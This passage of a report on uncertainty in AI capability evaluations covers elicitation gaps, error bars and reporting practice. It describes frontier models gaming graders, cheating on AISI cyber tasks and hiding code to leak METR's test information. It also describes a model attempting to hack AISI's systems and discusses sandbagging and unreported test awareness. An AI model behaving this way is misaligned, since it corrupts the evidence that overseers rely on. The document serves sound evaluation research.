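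A sceptic can accept that evaluators often use weak setups and still think test results exaggerate the danger. Evaluators want tasks that software can score, that start from the same position every time and that the model can finish within a budget. Each requirement can make a task easier than the real operation it represents.

### Passing without doing the task

NIST calls it "grader gaming" when a model exploits a gap in the automatic scoring to get a high score without doing the intended task. On some cyber tasks, for example, models crashed a server with a generic denial-of-service attack instead of exploiting the flaw the task was about.

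Many benchmarks have loopholes that can inflate scores. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, describes an agent that scored 100% on six benchmarks and about 98% on a seventh without solving any tasks. The researchers built it to find loopholes, so its scores don't show how often ordinary models use them.

For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI had a language model review runs of its cyber tasks and flag attempts to reach the goal through a shortcut that was out of scope or against the rules. Every model in the analysis attempted this in some runs. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats the figures as lower bounds because the reviewing model may have missed some cases.

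Many of these cheating attempts may have failed. AISI staff also read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and as far as they know, no successful cheating has inflated those results. Asking models about their cheating is a poor substitute for reading transcripts. When AISI did so, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often hadn't mentioned it in their written reasoning.

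False successes are a particular problem for evaluators who report the chance of at least one success across repeated runs. If a model passes a test through a loophole in 1% of runs, a hundred independent runs will include at least one false success about 63% of the time. One success proves the capability only if someone has checked that the model didn't use a loophole.

A false success can still be evidence of a different capability. AISI once misconfigured a cyber task, which made it impossible to solve. A model attempting the task ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. If the attempt had worked, the model would have hacked a real system without doing the assigned task.

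### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating had a very large effect on one evaluation in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon at a 50% success rate (AISI's estimates used 80%). METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

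METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Each interval also excludes the other method's point estimate, because the intervals don't account for the choice of method.

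The result is so sensitive partly because the suite has few long tasks. METR fits a curve relating a model's chance of completing a task to the time a human expert needs for it, then finds where the curve crosses 50% (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so a few changed results on long tasks can move that point a long way. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with this suite.

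All three ways of scoring the runs in which the model cheated rely on a doubtful assumption. Counting them as failures assumes the model couldn't have done those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes that using an exploit shows the same ability as doing the work. Leaving them out would be reasonable if the model cheated at random, but here doing so removed all the data for several informative long tasks.

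METR concluded that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged from these that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

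The same problem could arise in the invented 50-task example. Suppose the model cheated in 35 of the 250 runs, and 15 of those runs were among the 75 recorded successes. The success rate is 30% if the evaluator accepts every recorded success, 24% if cheating counts as failure, and 28% if the evaluator excludes the runs with cheating. But the model might have been able to succeed honestly in all 35 runs, which would have made the rate 38%. Cheating can therefore make the estimate too low as well as too high. To find out, the evaluator could close the loopholes and run those tasks again. Clearer instructions may also help, since METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

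### Answers the model has already seen

A model can also pass a test by looking up a published solution or remembering one. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, NIST looked for cases in which a model solved an exercise using an answer from the internet. It found three for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for nine other models. Evaluators can prevent models from looking up solutions by cutting off internet access, as AISI did for Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network.

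Answers in the training data are harder to rule out. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin checked 35 of the 46 task groups that METR's time-horizon suite took from a collection called HCAST. Eleven groups had public solutions, and in another ten the tasks were public. Witkin argues that models have almost certainly seen many of these solutions, which would raise their scores on some tasks and not others. However, a public solution doesn't prove that a model remembers it.

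Suppose the model in the 50-task example has memorised solutions to ten tasks and succeeds on them 90% of the time, while its success rate on the other 40 is 15%. Its average is still 30%, but its rate on new tasks is half that. More runs of the same tasks would not reveal the memorisation, but comparing its scores on public and unpublished tasks might, if the two groups were otherwise equally difficult.

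Whether memorised answers should count depends on the threat. A model that has memorised an attack on a well-known flaw can help someone attack any computer that still has the flaw. But reproducing that attack in a test is poor evidence that the model can find new flaws.

### Help that an attacker would not get

The exact feedback described earlier, on whether an answer is right, can raise scores above what an attacker without it would achieve. Information about the task can also raise scores, such as the sentence added in Project Naptime to tell the model that the program had a flaw. This hint is fair in a test of whether the model can exploit a known flaw, but an attacker looking at unfamiliar software doesn't know whether it has one.

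Zero Energy avoided that kind of help because AISI hadn't planted a way in, but the configuration error gave the models a head start. AISI, quoted by Mathur, described this as a position of "assumed compromise", although the models still had no login credentials. AISI plans to test future models from both outside and inside the network.

How much the head start matters depends on the access an attacker already has. If an attacker could reach the models' starting position only one time in five, even a model that always succeeded from there would give them a 20% chance overall. An attacker who already had that access would have a 100% chance with the same model.

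AISI also switched off the models' safeguards. That is realistic for an attacker who has stolen a model or can get around its safeguards, but not for an ordinary customer.

### Tidy tasks and missing defenders

Help Net Security reports that Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security team, and neither people nor AI responded to the attack. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections, including Credential Guard, because they didn't work well with the simulation. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove a model could evade a capable security team.

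Active defence can greatly reduce an AI attacker's success. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker on simulated networks without active defence, and its success ranged from 41% to 100% across scenarios. When they added AI defenders that strengthened the network and responded to intrusions, the attacker's success fell to between 0% and 55%. The two ranges don't cover exactly the same scenarios, so the difference between them is not a reliable estimate of the effect. Many real organisations also lack this kind of defence.

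Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. In METR's tasks, for instance, a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt, and the environment usually changes only when the model acts on it. In a real intrusion, one mistake could alert the defenders and end the attack.

METR also rated its tasks for messiness, and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported this result for models from 2019 to 2025, so the 30% is out of date for current models. Messiness can also make an attack easier. Real users and forgotten old systems, which Zero Energy lacked, can give an attacker an easy way in.

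### The dispute over benchmarks and real work

The best measurements of the difference between tests and real work come from software. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written code changes for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The share they would have accepted was, on average, 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. METR adjusted this figure because the maintainers approved only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had actually accepted.

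METR doesn't think this shows a limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually get comments and try again. METR also expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The figure doesn't apply directly to cyberattacks, because maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, which doesn't matter to an attacker as long as the code works.

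Automatic tests can also understate a capability. OpenAI notes that tests from real software projects are sometimes too strict, because their writers meant to check one specific change rather than every valid solution.

AI companies have also begun to publish results from their own research. The November 2026 instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. Success rates also varied by the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

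In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues from such data that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do. Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The OpenAI figure already includes a correction for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

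Part of this difference comes from how people measure task length. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, while a company's own researchers know their code and may need much less time. Naam mentions estimates that experts could be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold correction would reduce the ratios from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4. Naam's benchmark figures are also extrapolations from a general index of AI capability, not measured time horizons, so the remaining difference is quite uncertain.

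Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement in the workplace figures over time may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Human help can also make agents look more independent than they are. In the September instalment, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

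On the other hand, everyday use often elicits a model's capabilities poorly. A researcher doing a routine job has little reason to spend a week improving the prompt and scaffold, but an attacker with one valuable target might. Workplace success rates are therefore closer to the average rate in ordinary use than to the reachable rate. They are good evidence that a benchmark score may not carry over to daily work, but much weaker evidence about what a determined expert could achieve.

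### How the two directions combine

Errors in opposite directions cancel only if they affect an estimate of the same quantity. Exploited scoring and weak elicitation can both distort an estimate of the reachable rate on the test tasks. In the 50-task example, suppose 15 of the 75 successes were false because the model cheated, and it would otherwise have failed those runs. Its success rate without cheating, under the evaluator's setup, is then 24%. The attacker's reachable rate is still 45%, so the elicitation gap is 21 points, but the false successes make it look like 15. If the evaluator removes the false successes without improving the setup, the estimate moves further from 45%. As with the winner's curse, this isn't a reason to rely on one error to offset the other.

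Missing defenders affect a different quantity, the chance that a real attack succeeds. Suppose defenders would stop two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise work. The attacker's 45% on the test tasks then becomes 15% against a defended network. The measured 30% is halfway between these figures, but the errors don't cancel, because 30% is wrong for both purposes. The developer's 40% threshold applies to the test tasks, and 45% exceeds it. The 15% is the relevant figure for a company with a good security team, while a company without one may face something closer to 45%.

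An evaluator therefore has to state the two kinds of error separately and say which quantity each affects. Zero Energy has both kinds. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI regards its results as a floor on the models' abilities, partly because of the novel behaviour it observed. But Zero Energy had no security team, so the perfect score doesn't show how often the models would succeed against a defended company. Measuring that would require a test that includes defenders.

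## Can the missing capability be estimated and put into the error bars?

Evaluators can include the elicitation gap in their error bars by treating it as an unknown quantity with a range of plausible values. The calculation is easy, but runs under a single setup give no information about the gap. Evaluators have to estimate the range from other evidence, and good data are scarce.

### Adding an uncertain gap to the score

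By definition,

reachable rate = average rate under the evaluator's setup + elicitation gap.

Evaluators measure the first term with a known standard error and have to estimate the second. If the errors in the two terms are independent, their variances add up:

total standard deviation = √(standard error² + standard deviation of the gap²).

In the 50-task example, the measured rate is 30% and the standard error is 5.6 points. If there were no gap, the chance that the reachable rate exceeds the developer's 40% threshold would be about 4%. If the evaluator instead expects a gap of about 10 points, with a standard deviation of 8, the expected reachable rate is 40%, the total standard deviation is 9.8 points, and the chance of exceeding the threshold is 50%.

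| Assumed gap (points) | Chance of exceeding 40%, one run per task | Five runs per task | Unlimited runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6% | 4% | 3% |
| Mean 5, standard deviation 8 | 31% | 30% | 30% |
| Mean 10, standard deviation 8 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Mean 15, standard deviation 8 | 69% | 70% | 70% |

Once the calculation includes the gap, extra runs make little difference, and better information about the gap helps much more. If the evaluator could narrow the second row's standard deviation from 8 points to 3, the chance with five runs would fall from 30% to 22%.

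Assuming no gap, the 95% range is 19% to 41%, which excludes the attacker's true rate of 45%. Assuming a gap of 10 ± 8 points widens the range to 21% to 59%, which includes the true rate.

These figures assume a normal distribution, which gives the gap, estimated at 10 points, an 11% chance of being negative. A negative gap is plausible if the evaluators have better access to the model than the attacker, but impossible if the attacker can copy everything the evaluators did. A gamma distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, which is skewed and never goes below zero, lowers the chance of exceeding the threshold from 50% to 45%.

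### Where the numbers could come from

One source for an estimate is the improvement that people got from older models after the first evaluation, as in Project Naptime and comparisons of scaffolds. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. On the harder of two levels, the best scaffold beat the worst by 6 to 20 points, depending on the model. The five differences average 13 points, with a standard deviation of about 6. With only five models, a 95% range for the next model would be about 13 ± 17 points.

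Even that range is only a rough guide to an elicitation gap. It may overstate the gap, because the best scaffold usually differs more from the worst than from a typical one, and chance widens that difference further. One scaffold also had different tools from the other two. The range could also understate the gap, because an attacker might have something better than all three. A software fault affected many of the Claude Opus 4.7 runs, and excluding those runs doubled that model's difference from 14 to 28 points.

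Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. The results did not support this, so evaluators can't assume the gap will shrink as models improve.

A second team could also try to beat the first team's score. Suppose the evaluator expects a gap of 10 ± 8 points, and a second team then reaches 36% on the same tasks. Ignoring random error in the new result, the gap must be at least 6 points. Ruling out smaller gaps raises the expected gap to about 14 points and the chance of exceeding the threshold from 50% to about 68%. If the evaluator adopts the second team's setup, the expected remaining gap is about 8 points. If the second team finds no improvement, the evaluator should lower the estimate, but should lower it substantially only if that team would probably have found an improvement had one existed.

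Extrapolated compute curves can supply the part of the gap that comes from the attacker's larger token budget.

Where there are no measurements, evaluators can ask experts for estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses expert estimates to model whole risk scenarios, rather than elicitation. It repeatedly draws a value for each unknown from the experts' distributions and calculates the resulting risk. In almost all of the nine scenarios, the uncertainty grew with the assumed capability of the AI. The same method would work for an elicitation gap, but the accuracy of the result would depend on the accuracy of the experts' guesses.

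Evaluators already publish ranges for some other systematic errors. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) considers errors in the estimates of how long its tasks take humans. Correcting for them might lower the 50% time horizons of leading models by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. These errors make models look more capable than they are, which is the opposite of the effect of weak elicitation.

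### What a multilevel model can estimate

A multilevel model estimates several sources of variation together. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a framework for such models from the UK AI Security Institute. In one application, the probability p that a model succeeds on a task depends on a sum of effects:

log(p / (1 − p)) = model + difficulty level + reasoning effort + task.

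The left side is the log-odds of success. It can take any value, so the sum never implies a probability below 0 or above 1. A shift in log-odds that raises a 30% success rate to 40% would raise a 7% rate to only about 10.5%. Log-odds may therefore be a better scale than percentage points for applying a gap measured on one test to another test.

The method is Bayesian, so it starts with a prior distribution for each effect and updates it with the data. It also assumes that effects of the same kind come from a common distribution, and estimates its spread. This partial pooling moves estimates based on little data towards the overall average.

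Suppose the 50 tasks consist of ten types with five tasks each, and the model scores 60% on one type. With so few tasks, the standard error for that type is about 17 points. If the true rates of the types have a standard deviation of 10 points, the estimate keeps only

10² / (10² + 17²) = 26%

of the type's 30-point lead over the average. The pooled estimate is about 38% instead of 60%. It has less variance than the raw score, at the price of some bias for types that really are unusual. This trade is most useful when evaluators have fewer than about 20 results per evaluation, which is common when one agentic task can cost hundreds of dollars.

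A multilevel model also stops a large benchmark from dominating the overall score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling the questions gives 78%, which is close to the reasoning score mostly because there were more reasoning questions. The multilevel estimate is about halfway between the two domain scores. Which figure is better depends on whether the quantity being estimated should weight questions or domains equally.

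Luettgau and colleagues also ran four models on 165 GAIA tasks, ten times per task. On most tasks, a model either passed every time or failed every time. A beta-binomial version of the statistical model, which gives each task its own success rate, therefore fitted the results better than an ordinary binomial version.

Two of the models, o1 and o3-mini, ran at several levels of reasoning effort. More effort helped o3-mini at every difficulty level and o1 on all but the hardest tasks. The other two, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview, ran only without extra reasoning. Their estimated effect of reasoning effort was not distinguishable from zero, but more reasoning could still help them. The data contained no comparison between levels for these two models, so the estimate came from the prior.

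A setup effect has the same problem. If the evaluator adds a setup term to the equation but uses only one setup, the software will still produce an interval for the effect, which mostly reflects the prior.

An evaluator who tests several setups, ideally in a crossed design, can estimate how much success rates vary between them, which gives one possible estimate of the gap. Suppose the standard deviation across setups is 8 points, and an attacker can try 20 setups from the same pool and identify the best. The multiplier for 20 setups, given earlier, is 1.87, so the expected gap between the best setup and an average one is 1.87 × 8, or about 15 points. For an attacker who can try only four, it is about 8 points. This estimate only covers setups similar to those tested, so the evaluator can't use it to predict the effect of a new kind of tool.

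### Correcting failures one at a time

Evaluators can read the failed runs and correct the failures that a better setup would easily have avoided, instead of estimating the whole gap statistically. METR proposed this in its 2024 guidelines, which sort failures into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Examples | What the evaluator does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious | The scaffold cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses | Fix the fault and rerun, repair it and continue, or count the run as a success |
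| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try to improve performance on the development tasks, but let failures on the test tasks stand |
| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat the failure as spurious, or work on it with the development tasks and then treat what remains as real |

A spurious failure is easy to fix, and the fix works on nearly all tasks. The fix for a trade-off helps on some tasks but may hurt on others, since a model that checks its work less may make more mistakes. METR also looks at whether repeated mistakes go in the same direction. A model that always underestimates a task's difficulty probably has a correctable habit, while one that sometimes underestimates it and sometimes overestimates it may have a real limitation.

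The choice of correction can change whether a model reaches a threshold. In the 50-task example, suppose 25 of the 175 failures are spurious. If the evaluator counts them all as successes, the rate rises from 30% to 40%, which is the developer's threshold. If the evaluator instead fixes the faults and repeats those 25 runs, and the model succeeds as often as in the other 225, the rate rises only to 33%. Counting spurious failures as successes is more cautious, because it assumes the model would have succeeded in all of those runs without the faults.

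For example, according to a comment on *tdko's Shortform*, METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at 137 minutes, but it could have been 161 minutes, about 18% longer, without spurious failures.

METR's guidelines include safeguards against selective correction. A third party can read the transcripts and check how the evaluators classified each failure. If excluding or repeating runs lowers the score significantly, METR treats that as evidence of manipulation. Evaluators should also apply the whole procedure to a reference model and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically.

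This method still leaves part of the gap uncorrected. METR counts some failures as real even though a more sophisticated scaffold might prevent them, because building that scaffold would take a lot of work. A well-resourced attacker might do that work. METR had also not yet run a full evaluation with this procedure or tested whether the three kinds of failure behave as expected, and it called its recommendations "reasoned guesses".

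METR's more recent evaluations rely on several kinds of evidence rather than one corrected score. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning suggested that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the measurements were not misleading. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR again used reasoning traces, along with OpenAI's statements about the model's expected capabilities, training and elicitation. In 2026, after cheating made the measured time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol unreliable, METR also used evidence from outside its own tests.

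This broader approach can catch problems that correcting failed runs would miss. But some of the evidence comes from the developer, and METR's published time-horizon intervals don't explicitly account for elicitation. Starace notes that METR treats its published time horizons as reasonable lower bounds. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon paper, and less on the others.

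### Can elicitation set an upper bound?

A distribution for the gap implies at least a probable upper bound on capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can't establish upper bounds. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited everything a model can do, and further training or a new scaffold could turn a failure into a success. A model that can do parts of a dangerous task might also learn the rest from information it receives while working.

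Clymer's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (Redwood Research, 2025) instead sets out the conditions under which elicitation would provide a bound. It distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. The first is to have a team of testers stand in for human attackers. The bound then depends mainly on whether the testers have at least as much skill, labour and access as the attackers. A hundred full-time testers may well outdo any likely group of lone-wolf terrorists. Better scaffolds will appear over time, so the developer has to repeat the test and keep the model's parameters secure. If the parameters become public, the testers would have to stand in for the whole research community, which is probably impossible.

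The second purpose is to find out whether the model itself might perform better in real use than in the test. This requires more assumptions. A developer who only prompts a version of the model without safety training needs the first three assumptions in the table. A developer who fine-tunes the model on the dangerous capability needs the last three.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
| --- | --- |
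| The developer has listed the ways in which the model might underperform | The model underperforms in a way that nobody thought of |
| Training the model to be helpful has removed most of them | The model underperforms only on a few important tasks that were absent from training |
| Those that remain are unlikely | The model can recognise a test and has a reason to fail it |
| The model would also underperform on the fine-tuning tasks | There are only a few such tasks, and they don't include the one that matters |
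| The training signal penalises underperformance | People can't demonstrate or recognise the best performance |
| Training removes what it penalises | There are too few examples, or the model avoids trying the strategies that training would reward |

The third assumption has become harder to defend. In 2025, Clymer thought models could not yet sandbag on carefully chosen tasks. Models now often recognise tests without disclosing it, which is one of the abilities sandbagging requires, so a developer can no longer assume that models lack it.

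The fourth assumption can fail, as it did in the auditing game, where training on other tasks didn't unlock the model that underperformed only on hacking exercises. The fifth assumption is most doubtful for abilities beyond those of human experts. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of undiscovered kinds of attack.

Experiments with hidden abilities can test some of these assumptions, but they only show that elicitation can reach a previously observed level of performance, not whether the model can exceed it. A model might also sandbag on the test of elicitation itself.

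The two positions are closer than they seem, since neither claims that failed runs alone can rule out a capability. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations could in principle assess misuse if evaluators were better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities, but they think current evaluations don't meet this condition. Redwood Research treats how well elicitation works as an empirical question and allows for a safety margin if it is imperfect.

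Barnett and Thiergart are right that evaluators can't prove an upper bound on a model's capability by observing its failures. But a developer deciding on release needs only a low enough probability that the tests missed a lot of capability, not proof. That probability is hard to justify. Evaluators can compare their own skills, budgets and tools with those of an amateur attacker, but much of that information is secret for a state. If the model acts on its own, the missed capability may involve strategies that nobody has seen, so a precise probability would imply knowledge that evaluators don't have.

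How much elicitation is enough also remains unsettled. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance. Evaluators could put in more effort, adjusted for quality, than a likely attacker would, but the paper says this is probably too conservative. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound and says the developer will account for the remaining uncertainty. The quoted passage does not quantify that uncertainty.

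### How the bias can grow over time

Even a correct estimate of today's gap may be wrong for the next model. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models what happens when AI systems become more dangerous and tests do not keep up.

They place dangers on a single scale of severity and assume that evaluators report the highest level they detect. The tests have a sensitivity k, which is the rate of detections per unit of the scale. If k is constant and the true level is Y, the probability that the tests detect nothing above a lower level y is

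e^(−k(Y − y)).

The average amount by which the evaluators underestimate the danger is therefore

(1 − e^(−kY)) / k,

which approaches 1/k as Y grows. Doubling the sensitivity of the tests halves this long-run bias.

In one of their illustrations, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the danger threshold is 5, and two test suites have sensitivities of 2 and 0.5. By the time a model reaches level 10, even the weaker suite has less than a 10% chance of having missed the threshold. But if the sensitivity of both suites drops to 0.1 above level 6, that chance rises to 40%.

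The stronger suite still has only about a 10% chance of missing the threshold, but its estimates become much worse. By Bova and colleagues' formula, it underestimates the danger by an average of 0.5 units at level 6 and 3.6 units at level 10. An evaluator who measured the bias at level 6 and assumed it stayed the same would greatly underestimate the bias at level 10.

Putting all the effort into tests just above the current level is also risky, because evaluators may underestimate that level. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between these tests and tests for more severe dangers.

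The model is too simple to correct the results of a real evaluation. It assumes that dangers can be put in a single order and that tests never produce false positives, although cheating and leaked answers do produce them. Bova and colleagues also say that the sensitivity of real tests is hard to infer from published results. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and small token budgets have a similar effect because they hide more of a newer model's ability than an older one's.

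### Checking an estimate of the gap

To validate a gap estimate, evaluators would have to record it before anyone tries to improve on their result. A separate team with the attacker's assumed resources would then work on the same model, and the evaluators would compare that team's confirmed success rate with their forecast. METR's 2024 guidelines recommend this kind of check, as well as comparing projected performance with what the model later achieves.

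One comparison is not enough, because even a poor forecast can be right by luck. Suppose an evaluator's 95% intervals contain the reachable rate only 80% of the time. There would be a 38% chance that they contain it for at least nine out of ten models, so ten comparisons would do little to show that the intervals are wide enough.

In one informal check, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with new tasks and new evaluation software, and most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. This is reassuring about those two changes, but the old intervals were wide, and the same organisation did both rounds of elicitation. Another informal check comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, in which a METR researcher describes a case where AI agents did better than a naive reading of their time horizon would have suggested. This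 is only one case, and differences between the tasks could explain it.

A second team's result is also only a lower bound. If both teams miss the same technique, the measured gap will be too small and the forecast will look better than it is. Teams with different backgrounds and tools are less likely to miss the same technique.

Past gaps can also overstate the missing capability. People are more likely to publish a dramatic improvement than a failed attempt at one, so the published gaps may be larger than typical ones. Some also come from models that had no tools in the first test, which is now less common. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that future models may need less elaborate scaffolding because developers train them to work as agents, though they consider this very uncertain. A gap measured on an older model may therefore be too large for a new one on short tasks with standard tools,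 but too small on long tasks that the older model could not have done under any setup.

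## How should the uncertainty be reported to those who decide?

People who decide whether to release a model need to know how likely it is that the relevant actor could exceed the capability threshold. A score with a confidence interval doesn't tell them this, because the interval usually covers only random variation between runs and perhaps the choice of tasks. Evaluators have to add several other facts, most of which are quick to write down.

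| What to report | Why the reader needs it |
| --- | --- |
| Target quantity and actor | In the 50-task example, the average rate is 30% and the attacker's reachable rate is 45%, and a threshold could apply to either |
| Setups tried, and how the evaluators chose among them | A single setup may suit the model badly, and the best of many probably had some luck |
| Number of tasks and of runs per task | Five runs of 50 tasks give much less information about new tasks than one run of 250 |
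| Token budget, and whether success was still rising at the limit | If it was, a larger budget would probably raise the score |
| Method for calculating the interval | The standard error is 1.6 points for these 50 tasks and 5.6 points for similar ones |
| Treatment of refusals and cheating | This choice moved GPT-5.6 Sol's measured time horizon from 11 hours to more than 270 |
| Elicitation gap, with its own range | More runs don't reduce it, and a reader with a different attacker in mind needs to replace it |
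| Result that would have triggered the threshold | Otherwise the developer can decide what counts as acceptable after seeing the score |

Evaluators should report the gap on a separate line even if they also give a combined range. A reader who sees only a combined range, such as the earlier 21% to 59%, can't tell which part evaluators measured and which part they estimated from other models.

### Two reports of the same result

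A poor report of the 50-task example might read:

> The model succeeded in 30% of runs on our cyber tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 33%. This is well below the 40% threshold, so the model does not have dangerous cyber capabilities.

A better one might read:

> The model succeeded in 30% of runs (50 tasks, five runs each, one scaffold, 5 million tokens per run), and the 95% interval for similar tasks is 19% to 41%. The success rate was still rising at the token limit, and we counted refusals and cheating as failures. Results from older models suggest that a well-resourced attacker could raise the rate by another 10 percentage points (standard deviation 8). This gives about a 50% chance that the attacker's success rate would exceed 40%. We had promised to add safeguards if that chance reached 10%.

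Every number in the poor report is correct for the average rate on these 50 tasks under this setup. The mistake is using those numbers to draw a conclusion about what an attacker could do.

The better report's estimate of the gap may be wrong, but readers can see it and try another. With a gap of 5 ± 8 points, for example, the chance of exceeding the threshold falls to 30%. That is still three times the developer's limit, so the decision wouldn't change.

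### What METR's intervals include

METR publishes much of this information for its time horizons. It chooses a scaffold for each model on a small set of development tasks, then runs the model six times on each test task. It checks whether the model had enough tokens, and several people review any runs that might involve cheating.

METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

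To calculate such an interval, METR (2026) draws a random sample, with replacement, from its roughly 80 families of related tasks. It then samples tasks within each family and attempts within each task, and fits the curve again. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the resulting time horizons gives the interval. The interval therefore covers chance variation between runs and the choice of tasks, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty. It doesn't cover the choice of scaffold, the shape of the fitted curve or errors in the human completion times.

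The upper end of the interval is so high because no task in the suite takes a human more than about 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left few failures to set an upper limit on the estimate. Lee quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

METR also tried other reasonable ways of analysing the same runs:

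| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Leave out the tasks that are publicly available | 7 h 11 min |
| Correct for noise in the human completion times | 7 h 38 min |
| Do both | 5 h 20 min |

All of these are inside the interval but well below the central estimate. Most of METR's other variations also lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models. A reader who sees only the interval wouldn't know that the variations mostly lower the estimate.

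A fitted curve can lower a model's estimated time horizon even when the model's results improve. In one check, METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, and its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the curve slope gently, so it crossed 50% success at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter one.

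The choice of success rate matters even more. METR's figures imply that the same model's time horizon was about 70 minutes at an 80% success rate, roughly a tenth of its 12-hour horizon at 50%. A report that gives "12 hours" without the success rate omits this difference.

Even the 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is ambiguous, because it doesn't show how success varies between tasks. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. As with pass@k, readers need the results for each task to see this.

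### Checks by other people

METR publishes its data and analysis code, so others can test its assumptions. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. This widened the intervals by only 14%. But if all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the time horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon would become about 5 or 28 hours.

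Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the time horizons by 28–47%, but METR's correction for noise in the human times lowered them. It is therefore unclear whether errors in the human times make the published figures too high or too low overall. The trend is more reliable than the individual values, since the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. A reliable trend is more useful for forecasting future models than for comparing one model with a fixed threshold.

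*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. On METR's 228 tasks, difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots with the time horizons, so that readers can check whether human time is a good measure of difficulty in the range that concerns them.

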